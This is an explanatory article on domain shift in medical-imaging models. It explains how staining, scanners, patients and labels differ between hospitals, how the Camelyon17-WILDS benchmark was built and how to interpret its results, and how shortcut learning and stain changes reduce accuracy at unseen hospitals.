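# Medical imaging under domain shift: what Camelyon17 and HAM10000 show about models at new hospitals and clinics

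## What is domain shift in medical imaging?

Domain shift is a difference between the images or labels used to train a medical-imaging model and those found where the model is used. The model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a prediction, such as whether tissue contains tumour. Developers usually train it on labelled images from a few hospitals and hope that it will work at many others. But hospitals prepare tissue differently, use different scanners and cameras, treat different patients and do not always agree on how to label a lesion. The same model can therefore be accurate where it was developed and much less accurate elsewhere.

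Research on domain shift often uses two public datasets. Camelyon17-WILDS contains small images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the task is to identify those that contain tumour. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, built it to test models on an unseen hospital, so the training images come from some of the hospitals and the test images from another. HAM10000 contains 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, released it as a training set because varied images with reliable diagnoses were scarce. Researchers often use it to measure domain shift, though it was not designed for that.

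### How tissue becomes a set of patches

A pathology slide starts as tissue from a biopsy or an operation, which begins to decay as soon as it loses its blood supply. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories prepare this tissue. Staff first fix it, usually in a formaldehyde solution that links its proteins together and halts the decay. Poor fixation distorts the cells. Staff then remove the water with alcohol and xylene, replace it with paraffin wax and set the sample in a wax block. The tissue's orientation in the block determines which plane through it appears on the slide.

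A technician cuts the block into thin sections. Each laboratory chooses its own thickness, typically between 2 and 5 micrometres. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of thickness alone. They had one technician cut each of 16 thyroid specimens at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, stained all the slides in a single batch and scanned them on one scanner. Thicker sections came out darker and blurrier, with less distinct edges around the cell nuclei. Even within the usual range, nuclei in 2- and 5-micrometre sections differed measurably in brightness from those in 3-micrometre sections.

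Unstained tissue sections are almost transparent. The standard dyes are haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other tissue pink, together called H&E. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* gives several reasons why staining varies, including dyes that degrade in storage and pathologists who prefer more of one colour. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes an experiment in which the ratio of the two dyes in the same tissue differed by 0.47% on average between stainings on one day, and by 8.32% between stainings on different days. A comparison of 247 laboratories in a British quality-assurance scheme showed "a wide landscape of stain variation", according to a talk abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV25 Schedule of Events*. Automatic staining machines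 reduce these differences but do not eliminate them.

A technician covers the section with glass or film, sometimes trapping an air bubble. A scanner then turns the slide into a whole-slide image, a digital scan that can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side. Two scanners may both work at 40× magnification, but one may record 0.5 micrometres of tissue per pixel and the other 0.25, so the same nucleus is twice as many pixels wide in the second image. Colours can also differ between scanners, and *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* describes a set of slides that looked pink overall from one manufacturer's scanner and more purple from another's. File formats and compression methods add further differences.

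A whole-slide image is too large for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into small squares, called patches, and the model classifies each patch separately. Whatever patch size and magnification they choose, the model cannot use the tissue outside the patch. If a slide is bad, a pathologist can usually ask the laboratory to cut a new section, as Dammak and colleagues point out, but the model has to use the image it is given.

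### How a skin lesion becomes an image

Skin images take fewer steps to produce, but the steps vary more. A dermatoscope is a magnifier with its own light that makes structures under the skin's surface visible by suppressing the surface reflection. It uses either non-polarised light, with gel or alcohol between the instrument and the skin, or polarised light. According to *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* (Camaj Deda, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022), non-polarised light is better for structures near the surface, and polarised light for deeper ones such as blood vessels and collagen. The guidelines leave the choice to the user. The camera may be a phone with an adaptor, an ordinary digital camera or part of a complete system, and the guidelines mention no recommended standard for calibrating its colours.

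The choice of dermatoscope can affect how clearly diagnostic structures appear in a photograph. In *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, published in November 2026, Pietkiewicz, Koper and colleagues photographed lesions at a practice in Poznań, Poland, with up to seven commercial dermatoscopes and the same phone camera. Twenty dermatoscopists then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they could see certain diagnostic structures in 61 lesions. The weakest device received a 1 or a 2 in 69.5% of its ratings, compared with 16.7% for the best device. The raters knew which structures to look for, and the study does not show what a model would do with the same photographs, but a model also cannot use a structure that leaves no trace in them.

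Clinics also handle images differently after taking them. The oldest Vienna images in HAM10000 were film slides, which Tschandl and colleagues scanned, cropped around the lesion and corrected for colour by hand, while the Queensland images came from PowerPoint files.

### Domains, and four ways in which they differ

A domain is the source of a set of images, such as one hospital, clinic or scanner. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a domain as the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and labels Y, which describes how often each kind of image occurs with each label. Domain shift then means that P(X, Y) differs between the training hospitals and the hospital where the model is used.

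That definition covers any difference, but in practice it helps to know where the difference comes from. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts shifts by their causes. It adds a third quantity, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it.

*Acquisition shift* is a change in P(X | Z), meaning that the same anatomy produces a different image. The slides that looked pink from one scanner and purple from another are a pure example, because the tissue and the stain were identical.

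*Population shift* is a change in P(Z), the mix of patients, who may differ in age, sex, ethnicity, habits or genes. In HAM10000, the Vienna patients came to a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma and often had many moles. The Queensland patients typically had severe sun damage, which leaves brown spots and widened blood vessels in the skin around the lesion.

*Prevalence shift* is a change in P(Y), the share of cases that have the disease. For example, in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from a third collection, iCAD.

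*Annotation shift* is a change in P(Y | X), so the same image would get a different label. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues give the example of mitosis detection, the search for dividing cells, where annotators disagree about the same cell. Hospitals may also use different grading scales, or trainees may label images at one site and senior doctors at another.

Castro and colleagues have a fifth category, manifestation shift, for cases where the disease itself looks different in the body, such as cancer cells at an early and a late stage. Authors use these terms differently. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues call a difference between scanners "covariate shift", a term that Castro and colleagues equate with population shift. Some authors use "domain shift" only for differences in acquisition, but in the broad sense it covers all five categories.

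Distinguishing between these shifts matters because their remedies differ. Developers can often correct for a change in prevalence by recalibrating the model's outputs, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this relies on nothing else having changed. Methods that correct for a new scanner fail when prevalence has changed. The two shifts can be hard to tell apart from the model's outputs. If a model flags more patients at a new hospital, more of the hospital's patients may have cancer, or its scanner may make healthy tissue look suspicious. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for annotation shift other than the tedious work of reconciling the labels or annotating some of the images again.

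The source of the labels also matters. When a laboratory diagnoses melanoma from a biopsy, the disease causes what the photograph shows, and editing the photograph would not change the diagnosis. If a doctor instead labels the photograph by eye, the image causes the label. Biopsy labels are more trustworthy, but they introduce a bias because doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions does not represent pigmented lesions in general.

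In practice, several kinds of shift usually occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin images from clinics in the United States with images from Australia and New Zealand and finds differences in technology, demographics and disease prevalence. Such combinations can mislead a model during training. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in a clinic with ordinary scanners and older patients. The model might learn that image quality predicts cancer risk. Image quality would then be a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

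### Training a model and testing it

Standard training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the training images from all hospitals and adjusts the model to minimise its average error on them, regardless of which hospital each image came from. Developers hold back a validation set to monitor progress and choose settings, and a test set for the final measurement.

A test is in-distribution if its images come from the same domains as the training images, and out-of-distribution if they come from domains absent from the training data. External validation is the clinical counterpart of an out-of-distribution test. It means testing a finished model on data from a site that took no part in its development. Domain generalisation is the attempt to do well on such a test by training on several domains, with no data from the new one.

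Koh and colleagues explain that the gap between a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution results can be a misleading measure of the damage from a shift. The new hospital's images may be harder, in which case even a model trained there would do worse. A cleaner comparison is to train a second model on data that include the new hospital, then test both models on the same held-out images from that hospital. This requires many labelled images from the new site, which developers often do not have.

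Many developers no longer train the whole model themselves. They start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on very many images, which turns each new image into a list of numbers called features. UNI, a foundation model for pathology, was pretrained on more than 100,000 whole-slide images (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026, *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*). Developers commonly leave the foundation model as it is and train only a small classifier on its features. If that classifier is linear, it is called a linear probe. A linear probe can do little more than weigh the features, so developers can learn a good deal from its results about what those features contain.

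### Measuring performance

Most classifiers give each image a score, and images that score above the operating threshold count as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags as positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity but may reduce specificity.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, and it depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, a model that labels every lesion benign is 95% accurate but misses every melanoma. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct answers in each class, which gives the same model 50%. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* makes this point about HAM10000, where most lesions are ordinary moles. Camelyon17-WILDS has equal numbers of tumour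 and normal patches, so plain accuracy works well enough there.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't reflect a common problem in which scores shift relative to the threshold a clinic uses. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but fewer cancers reach the threshold, and the clinic misses patients the model would have flagged before.

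## How does Camelyon17 test a model on an unseen hospital?

The Camelyon17 slides come from a 2017 competition on staging breast cancer, in which every hospital supplied both training and test slides. Koh and colleagues later created the test on an unseen hospital by cutting 50 of the slides into patches and keeping two of the five hospitals out of training.

### The original competition

Breast cancer usually spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. Surgeons inject a dye or a radioactive tracer near the tumour to find the node that the tumour drains to first. They remove that node, and a pathologist searches it for metastases, which are deposits of cancer that has spread. A macrometastasis is larger than 2 mm. A micrometastasis is between 0.2 and 2 mm across or contains more than 200 cells, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells. The size of the metastases and the number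 of affected nodes determine the patient's pN stage, which helps doctors choose a treatment.

Entrants in the competition had to write a program that could work out this stage from slides. *From detection of individual metastases to classification of lymph node status* (Bandi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018) describes the task and its results. The organisers released 1,000 whole-slide images, 200 from each of five Dutch centres: Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital in Nijmegen, University Medical Center Utrecht, Rijnstate Hospital in Arnhem, and the pathology laboratory LabPON in Hengelo. Most such lymph nodes contain no cancer, so the organisers picked more slides with metastases than a hospital would normally see.

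The Camelyon17 organisers created artificial patients because no hospital had an even spread of stages. They grouped five slides from five different people at the same centre and treated them as five lymph nodes from one patient. Each centre contributed 40 of these artificial patients, 20 for training and 20 for testing. This made the mix of stages more comparable between hospitals.

The score was a weighted kappa, which measures agreement between the predicted and the true stages. The five stages are numbered in order, and the penalty for predicting stage *j* for a patient at stage *i* is (*i* − *j*)², so an error of two stages has four times the penalty of an error of one. Kappa is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average penalty for the program's predictions and *D*ₑ is the average penalty expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for agreement at chance level.

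Twenty-three teams entered by the first deadline, with scores from −0.13 to 0.90. The winner, the Korean company Lunit, correctly staged 76 of the 100 test patients. Its program did well on large metastases and tumour-free slides, but it recognised only 11.4% of the slides whose only tumour was isolated cells.

All five hospitals appeared in both the training and the test set, so these are in-distribution results. The organisers wanted variety in staining and scanning, and most teams randomly altered the colours of their training images to cope with it. But a kappa of 0.90 on these hospitals is weak evidence of how well the program would do on slides from a sixth.

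### From 50 slides to 455,954 patches

Patches can only be labelled if the tumour has been marked on the slide, which the organisers had done for 50 of the 500 training slides, ten from each hospital. According to *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018), trained observers outlined the metastases and a second person checked each slide. Where the H&E stain left doubt, they looked at a neighbouring section stained for the protein cytokeratin, which makes metastases much easier to spot.

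Koh and colleagues built Camelyon17-WILDS from these 50 slides. They used each slide at a quarter of its full resolution, so that one pixel covers about one micrometre of tissue. They cut out patches of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap but their central squares of 32 by 32 pixels do not.

Only the central square determines the label. A patch counts as tumour if any pixel in the square lies inside a tumour outline, and as normal if none does and normal tissue fills at least 20% of the square. Koh and colleagues discarded the remaining patches, which show mostly empty glass. The area around the square only gives the model some context, so a "normal" patch can have tumour near its edge, as Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*.

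Most slides contain far more normal tissue than tumour. Koh and colleagues kept nearly all the tumour patches, discarding some from the one slide that had more tumour than normal patches. They drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both. Differences in tumour prevalence therefore cannot explain a fall in accuracy from one hospital to another.

They then took the training patches from three hospitals, a validation set for choosing settings from a fourth, and the test set from the fifth. They also held back some patches from the training hospitals as an in-distribution validation set. The table gives the size of each part and the accuracy that standard training reached in 2021, with the standard deviation over ten runs in brackets.

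| Part | Slides | Patches | Accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 | – |
| In-distribution validation, same three hospitals | the same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Validation hospital | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% (3.1) |
| Test hospital | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% (6.4) |

The in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Because the patches overlap, a validation patch can share two-thirds of its pixels with a training patch. So the 93.2% measures how well a model classifies more tissue from slides it was trained on, which is easier than classifying tissue from a new patient's slide at the same hospital.

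Siddique and colleagues split the data in a way that gives some idea of how much easier. They kept some patients from the three training hospitals entirely out of training, then trained a ResNet18, a widely used image network, on the others. On the new patients from familiar hospitals, the network correctly identified 65.9% of tumour patches and 98.9% of normal ones, an average of 82.4%. Its accuracy at the two unfamiliar hospitals was 58.9% and 67.6%. The drop from 82.4% is still large, but it starts from a lower point than the WILDS figures suggest. The comparison is rough because there were only three new patients from familiar hospitals.

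### The 2021 baseline and its run-to-run variation

The results in the table come from a DenseNet-121, another standard image network, which Koh and colleagues trained from random starting weights. It misclassified about 7% of patches on familiar slides and about 30% at the test hospital. Newer methods do considerably better, so these figures are now mainly a historical reference point.

Accuracy at the test hospital also varied widely between runs. The ten runs used the same images and settings, and differed only in the random starting weights and the order in which the network saw the patches. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, about twice that at the validation hospital. Two networks that were equally accurate at the validation hospital could have very different accuracy at the test hospital.

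Koh and colleagues call this a subtle failure mode. Some of the networks worked well at the test hospital, but no one could reliably tell which ones from the training or validation data. A developer who trained one network and checked it at one outside hospital would be relying partly on luck at the next one.

This variation also makes it hard to compare methods. A standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs leaves the average uncertain by about 2 points (6.4/√10). If two methods both vary this much, their ten-run averages have to differ by nearly 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With three runs each, the difference would have to be about 10 points. Submissions to the WILDS leaderboard are therefore expected to include ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most of its other datasets. Koh and colleagues also planned separate rankings for methods that use pretraining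 or techniques aimed at colour, so that a gain from extra data or stain correction would not be mistaken for one from a better general training method.

### Tuning on familiar hospitals

The baseline could have had a much higher in-distribution score. Koh and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much the network changes at each training step, and several penalties on large weights. They trained for five passes through the data and kept the network from the pass that scored best on a validation set. The results depended heavily on which validation set they used.

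Choosing the settings and the stopping point on patches from the training hospitals gave 98.7% accuracy on such patches, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 65.8% at the test hospital. Choosing them on the fourth hospital instead gave the figures in the table, 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital.

The likely reason is that a model can score well on patches from the training hospitals by using any feature that helps there. Suppose one network recognises tumour by the shape of the cells and another relies partly on a shade of purple found only in those hospitals' slides. Both can score close to 99% on familiar slides, so those scores give a developer no reason to prefer the first network. Testing on slides from a fourth hospital with a different purple can reveal the second network's reliance on colour. But tuning on the fourth hospital doesn't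 protect accuracy at the first three, which would explain why the in-distribution score became lower and more erratic.

The improvement at the test hospital was a modest 4.5 points, less than twice its standard error of about 2.5, so it could be chance. Koh and colleagues report that this choice gave similar or slightly better results across their datasets. The tuning method has a much clearer effect on the gap between familiar slides and the test hospital, which is 22.9 points with one method and 32.9 with the other. A quoted gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the tuning method is also reported.

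Tuning on the fourth hospital also inflates the 84.9% measured there, because Koh and colleagues stopped training when that score was highest. Siddique and colleagues did not use the fourth hospital for any such choice, and their ResNet18 did worse there (58.9%) than at the test hospital (67.6%), the reverse of the order in the WILDS results. So it would be a mistake to read 84.9% and 70.3% as the effects of a mild and a severe shift.

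### Are the test hospital's images simply harder?

Some of the 23-point fall could come from harder images at the test hospital rather than from domain shift. Developers can check this by adding images from that hospital to the training data, but with only ten slides, few can be moved from the test set to training.

Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen test slide into the training set and tested on the remaining nine. The slide held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the test patches and under 2% of the enlarged training set. Networks trained with the extra slide scored 82.9% on the nine slides, compared with 71.0% for the original networks.

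Both figures come from the same test images, so image difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. A 2% increase in training data is also unlikely to add 12 points by itself. The extra slide added a sample of how this hospital's tissue looks, so the gain is good evidence that at least half of the fall came from the shift.

The test doesn't explain the other half of the accuracy gap. Accuracy with the extra slide was still about 10 points below the 93.2% on familiar slides. One slide may be too few to learn how a hospital's slides look, and Koh and colleagues expect that the test underestimates what a network could achieve with more. Some of the remaining gap is presumably there because the 93.2% was measured on slides already used in training. Some of the new hospital's images may also be harder to classify, but Siddique and colleagues' classifier reached 86.8% there without training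 on any of its slides.

The standard deviation was 9.8 points with the extra slide and 6.3 without it, so the benefit varied a lot from run to run. All ten runs used the same slide, and another might have helped more or less. A hospital that labels a single slide therefore can't count on gaining 12 points.

### Which scanner did the test hospital use?

If the network's training data included no slides from the test hospital's make of scanner, that would be an obvious possible reason for part of the fall. According to Litjens and colleagues, Radboud scanned its own slides and those from Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate on a 3DHistech scanner, while Utrecht used a Hamamatsu and LabPON a Philips.

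The WILDS files identify hospitals only by number. Centres 0, 3 and 4 are for training, centre 1 is for validation and centre 2 is for testing. Siddique and colleagues note that no authenticated key links these numbers to names. The best clue is the order in which Bandi and colleagues list the hospitals in their tables. The last column below matches the numbers to hospitals, assuming they follow that order.

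| Hospital | Scanner | Micrometres per pixel | Inferred role in WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canisius-Wilhelmina | 3DHistech | 0.24 | Training (0) |
| Rijnstate | 3DHistech | 0.24 | Validation (1) |
| Utrecht | Hamamatsu | 0.23 | Test (2) |
| Radboud | 3DHistech | 0.24 | Training (3) |
| LabPON | Philips | 0.25 | Training (4) |

On this reading the test hospital is Utrecht, and its make of scanner does not occur in the training data. That would fit with Koh and colleagues' choice of the hospital with the most visually distinctive patches as the test hospital. But Litjens and colleagues list the same hospitals alphabetically by abbreviation. If the hospital numbers followed that order, the test hospital would be Rijnstate, and the training data would include many slides from the same scanner. Utrecht seems more likely, but this is an inference.

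Even if it is right, errors on Utrecht's slides could not be attributed to the scanner alone. The slides would differ from the training slides in scanner, staining and patients, and the dataset provides no way to separate these effects. Magnification is only a minor issue, because the pixel sizes differ by less than 10%.

Slides from three of the hospitals went through Radboud's scanner, so differences among their images must come mainly from the patients and from how the tissue was prepared. If Rijnstate is the validation hospital, two of the three training hospitals shared its scanner, and scanner differences would explain few of the model's errors there.

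### One distinctive hospital and ten slides

Koh and colleagues wanted a test that would be difficult for models trained in the standard way, and they included only datasets where accuracy fell substantially. Choosing the hospital that looked most different suited that purpose, but it means that 70.3% doesn't estimate how well a model would do at a typical new hospital. Results differed greatly between their two outside hospitals, and they conclude that evaluating a model at only one may not be enough.

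Leaving out each hospital in turn would give a fairer picture. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (Ahmed and Namira, 2026) does this with 492 slides from the competition's training portion, so each slide is used once as a test slide from an unseen hospital. Its task is different, judging whole slides, so its scores are not comparable with those from WILDS. The same rotation would be possible with the WILDS patches, but it would require training five sets of networks.

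The test set is also effectively smaller than its 85,054 patches, because they come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share a patient, staining and often a tumour. If one slide is unusually pale, the model may misclassify thousands of patches at once. The standard deviation over ten runs measures how much the result varies with the random start, but not with the choice of patients, because every run uses the same ten slides.

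Siddique and colleagues estimated this second kind of uncertainty. They repeatedly resampled the test hospital's nine patient groups, keeping each group's patches together, and recalculated the AUC each time. For the ResNet18, the AUC was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.85. At the validation hospital, with eight groups, the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.87. Other networks would have different intervals, but any model tested on these slides is tested on the same small number of patients. The nine groups are also artificial patients from the competition, so they may not correspond exactly to nine people.

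Large tumours also dominate the score. Koh and colleagues kept nearly every tumour patch, so a slide with a macrometastasis can contribute thousands, while a slide with isolated tumour cells contributes very few. Ahmed and Namira used tiles only slightly larger than the WILDS patches. Their slides averaged about 8,000 tiles each, but on slides with isolated tumour cells, the median outlined lesion touched two tiles.

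Of the 50 slides in Camelyon17-WILDS, 16 had nothing larger than isolated tumour cells. A network could miss the tumour on all 16 and lose almost no patch accuracy. When Ahmed and Namira applied a whole-slide classifier to unseen hospitals, it separated slides with any metastasis from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93, but the AUC was 0.75 for slides with only isolated tumour cells.

### Errors in the labels

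The Camelyon labels contain some mistakes. The organisers found the first few by looking at slides on which the best competition programs disagreed with the official label. They then corrected the labels of 3 of the 1,399 slides in the 2017 competition and its 2016 predecessor, which had used slides only from Radboud and Utrecht.

In a later and much larger review, *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2024), pathologists re-examined all 1,399 slides and removed 49. Of these, 12 were out of focus and 26 showed the effects of earlier cancer treatment, which can leave dead or scarred tissue where tumour used to be. The others had poor staining or general quality, or areas that might or might not be cancer. The pathologists also corrected slide labels, redrew inaccurate outlines and added missing ones. When Ling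 and colleagues compared whole-slide methods on the old and new versions of the 2017 data, the ranking changed somewhat, but the same method stayed on top.

The corrected slide labels hardly matter for WILDS. All 50 of its slides come from the competition's 500 training slides. The review removed eight of those 500, and Ahmed and Namira count three changed labels among the remaining 492, each from macrometastasis to micrometastasis. Both labels indicate tumour, so a patch inside the outline would have the same label either way.

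Changes to the outlines may matter more, because one pixel of tumour is enough to decide a patch's label. Moving an outline by a few micrometres can therefore turn a normal patch into a tumour patch. According to CAMELYON17's *Downloading the data set*, the observers outlined all the larger metastases but not all the isolated tumour cells. A patch with tumour cells in its centre may therefore be labelled normal if nobody outlined them, and a network that correctly finds them is marked wrong.

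These errors are unlikely to explain much of the fall at the test hospital. With in-distribution tuning, networks matched 98.7% of the labels on held-back patches from the training hospitals, which would be impossible if more than one or two in a hundred of those labels were wrong at random. The same small group of observers outlined the slides from all five hospitals, using the same rules and cytokeratin stain, so there is no obvious reason for the labels to be much worse at the test hospital. Label errors matter more when comparing today's best methods, whose scores can differ by a point or less.

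## Why do models trained at some hospitals fail at another?

A model can fail at a new hospital because it learned to recognise the hospitals in its training data, or because it learned a real sign of disease that looks different elsewhere. If the disease is more common at one training hospital than another, recognising the hospital helps the model predict the diagnosis, but this doesn't help at a hospital it has never seen. A real sign, such as the dark staining of crowded tumour nuclei, still indicates disease at the new hospital, but the model may apply a threshold that suits only the training hospitals.

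### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

In the best-known example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on X-rays of other patients from both places and on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

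On new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, the model had an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure can be higher than both because the AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative image, and in most pairs from the combined set, the two images come from different hospitals. Given the prevalences above, about 73% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A model can get all of these pairs right by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs look like.

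Zech and colleagues tested how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia by scoring each image with its hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUC of 0.861. If a model separated the two hospitals perfectly and ranked images within each hospital as well as theirs did, its combined AUC would be about 0.93, almost exactly what they measured.

The model's AUC fell from 0.931 on the two training hospitals combined to 0.815 in Indiana. But 0.815 is slightly higher than its AUC within either training hospital, and higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that models trained at only one of the two hospitals reached in Indiana. So the main problem was that 0.931 overstated how well the model could find pneumonia, even at the training hospitals.

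A network trained to name the source of an X-ray correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

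The same thing can happen within one hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could have used the make of scanner as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

Hospitals differ in many ways besides prevalence, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They drew 10,000 patients from each training hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied the share of cases from each hospital.

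| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the imbalance grew, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the size of the fall is much less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% intervals for 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) and 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

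Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, created the same kind of shortcut in Camelyon17 images. They used two of the hospitals, one with pinker slides and one with more purple ones. In their 800 training images, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the tumour images came from the other, leaving only eight exceptions of each kind.

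A ResNet-18 trained on these images was 99.0% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and tumour images from each hospital. A model that based its predictions only on the hospital would score 98% and 50%, so this network relied almost entirely on the hospital. In the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it was right 9.2% of the time. It classified all 16 exceptions in the training set correctly, probably by memorising them.

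Delzer and Bender also tried a weaker link between hospital and diagnosis, with healthy images drawn equally from both hospitals and 98% of tumour images from one. Test accuracy was 75.4% overall and 42.1% for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis. They attribute the failures to simplicity bias, networks' tendency to learn easy features, such as a colour cast, over complex ones, such as the arrangement of cells. Their results on other datasets fit this explanation. In photographs of faces, a watermark did more damage as a shortcut than the person's gender, which is harder for a network to detect.

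### When a real sign of disease changes its scale

Every hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so knowing the hospital would not help a model tell them apart. The shortcut in the chest X-ray study therefore can't explain the fall in accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS.

The balancing still allows subtler shortcuts. Koh and colleagues did not balance the classes within each slide, so a slide's shade may help predict the label. A model could also recognise which training hospital a patch came from and apply a different threshold for each, but it would have no suitable threshold for a new hospital.

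A model that has learned no shortcuts can still fail if the new hospital stains its tissue differently. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in similar datasets.

Suppose that a model classifies patches only by how darkly they are stained, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that tumour patches tend to be darker. At the training hospitals, darkness follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 for normal patches and 0.7 for tumour patches, and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. The two classes are equally common, so the best threshold is halfway between the means, at 0.55. This is 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so the model classifies Φ(1.5) = 93.3% of patches correctly, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

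If a new hospital stains everything 0.15 darker, the average normal patch is exactly at the threshold, so the model calls half of all normal patches tumour. The table also shows what happens if the staining is 0.15 paler, or if the contrast between normal and tumour tissue is halved.

| Hospital | Mean darkness, normal and tumour | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
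| Training hospitals | 0.40 and 0.70 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.983 |
| 0.15 darker | 0.55 and 0.85 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 0.983 |
| 0.15 paler | 0.25 and 0.55 | 50.0% | 99.9% | 74.9% | 0.983 |
| Half the contrast | 0.475 and 0.625 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 0.856 |

Uniformly darker staining does not change how patches rank by darkness, so the AUC stays the same. At either hospital, the difference in darkness between a random tumour patch and a random normal patch has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. The tumour patch is therefore darker with probability Φ(0.3/0.141) = 98.3%.

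Darker and paler staining reduce accuracy equally, but darker staining causes false alarms, while paler staining makes the model miss half the tumour patches. Moving the threshold to 0.70 at the hospital with darker staining, or to 0.40 at the one with paler staining, would restore accuracy to 93.3%. No threshold would help at the hospital with less contrast, where the values for tumour and normal tissue overlap more.

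Real shifts are rarely a uniform change in darkness. The ResNet18 that Siddique and colleagues tested had an AUC of only 0.77 at the WILDS test hospital, so its ranking of patches had worsened too, and moving the threshold would not have been enough. Staining that varies from slide to slide could cause this. The model might rank patches correctly within each slide but still score a normal patch from a dark slide higher than a tumour patch from a pale one.

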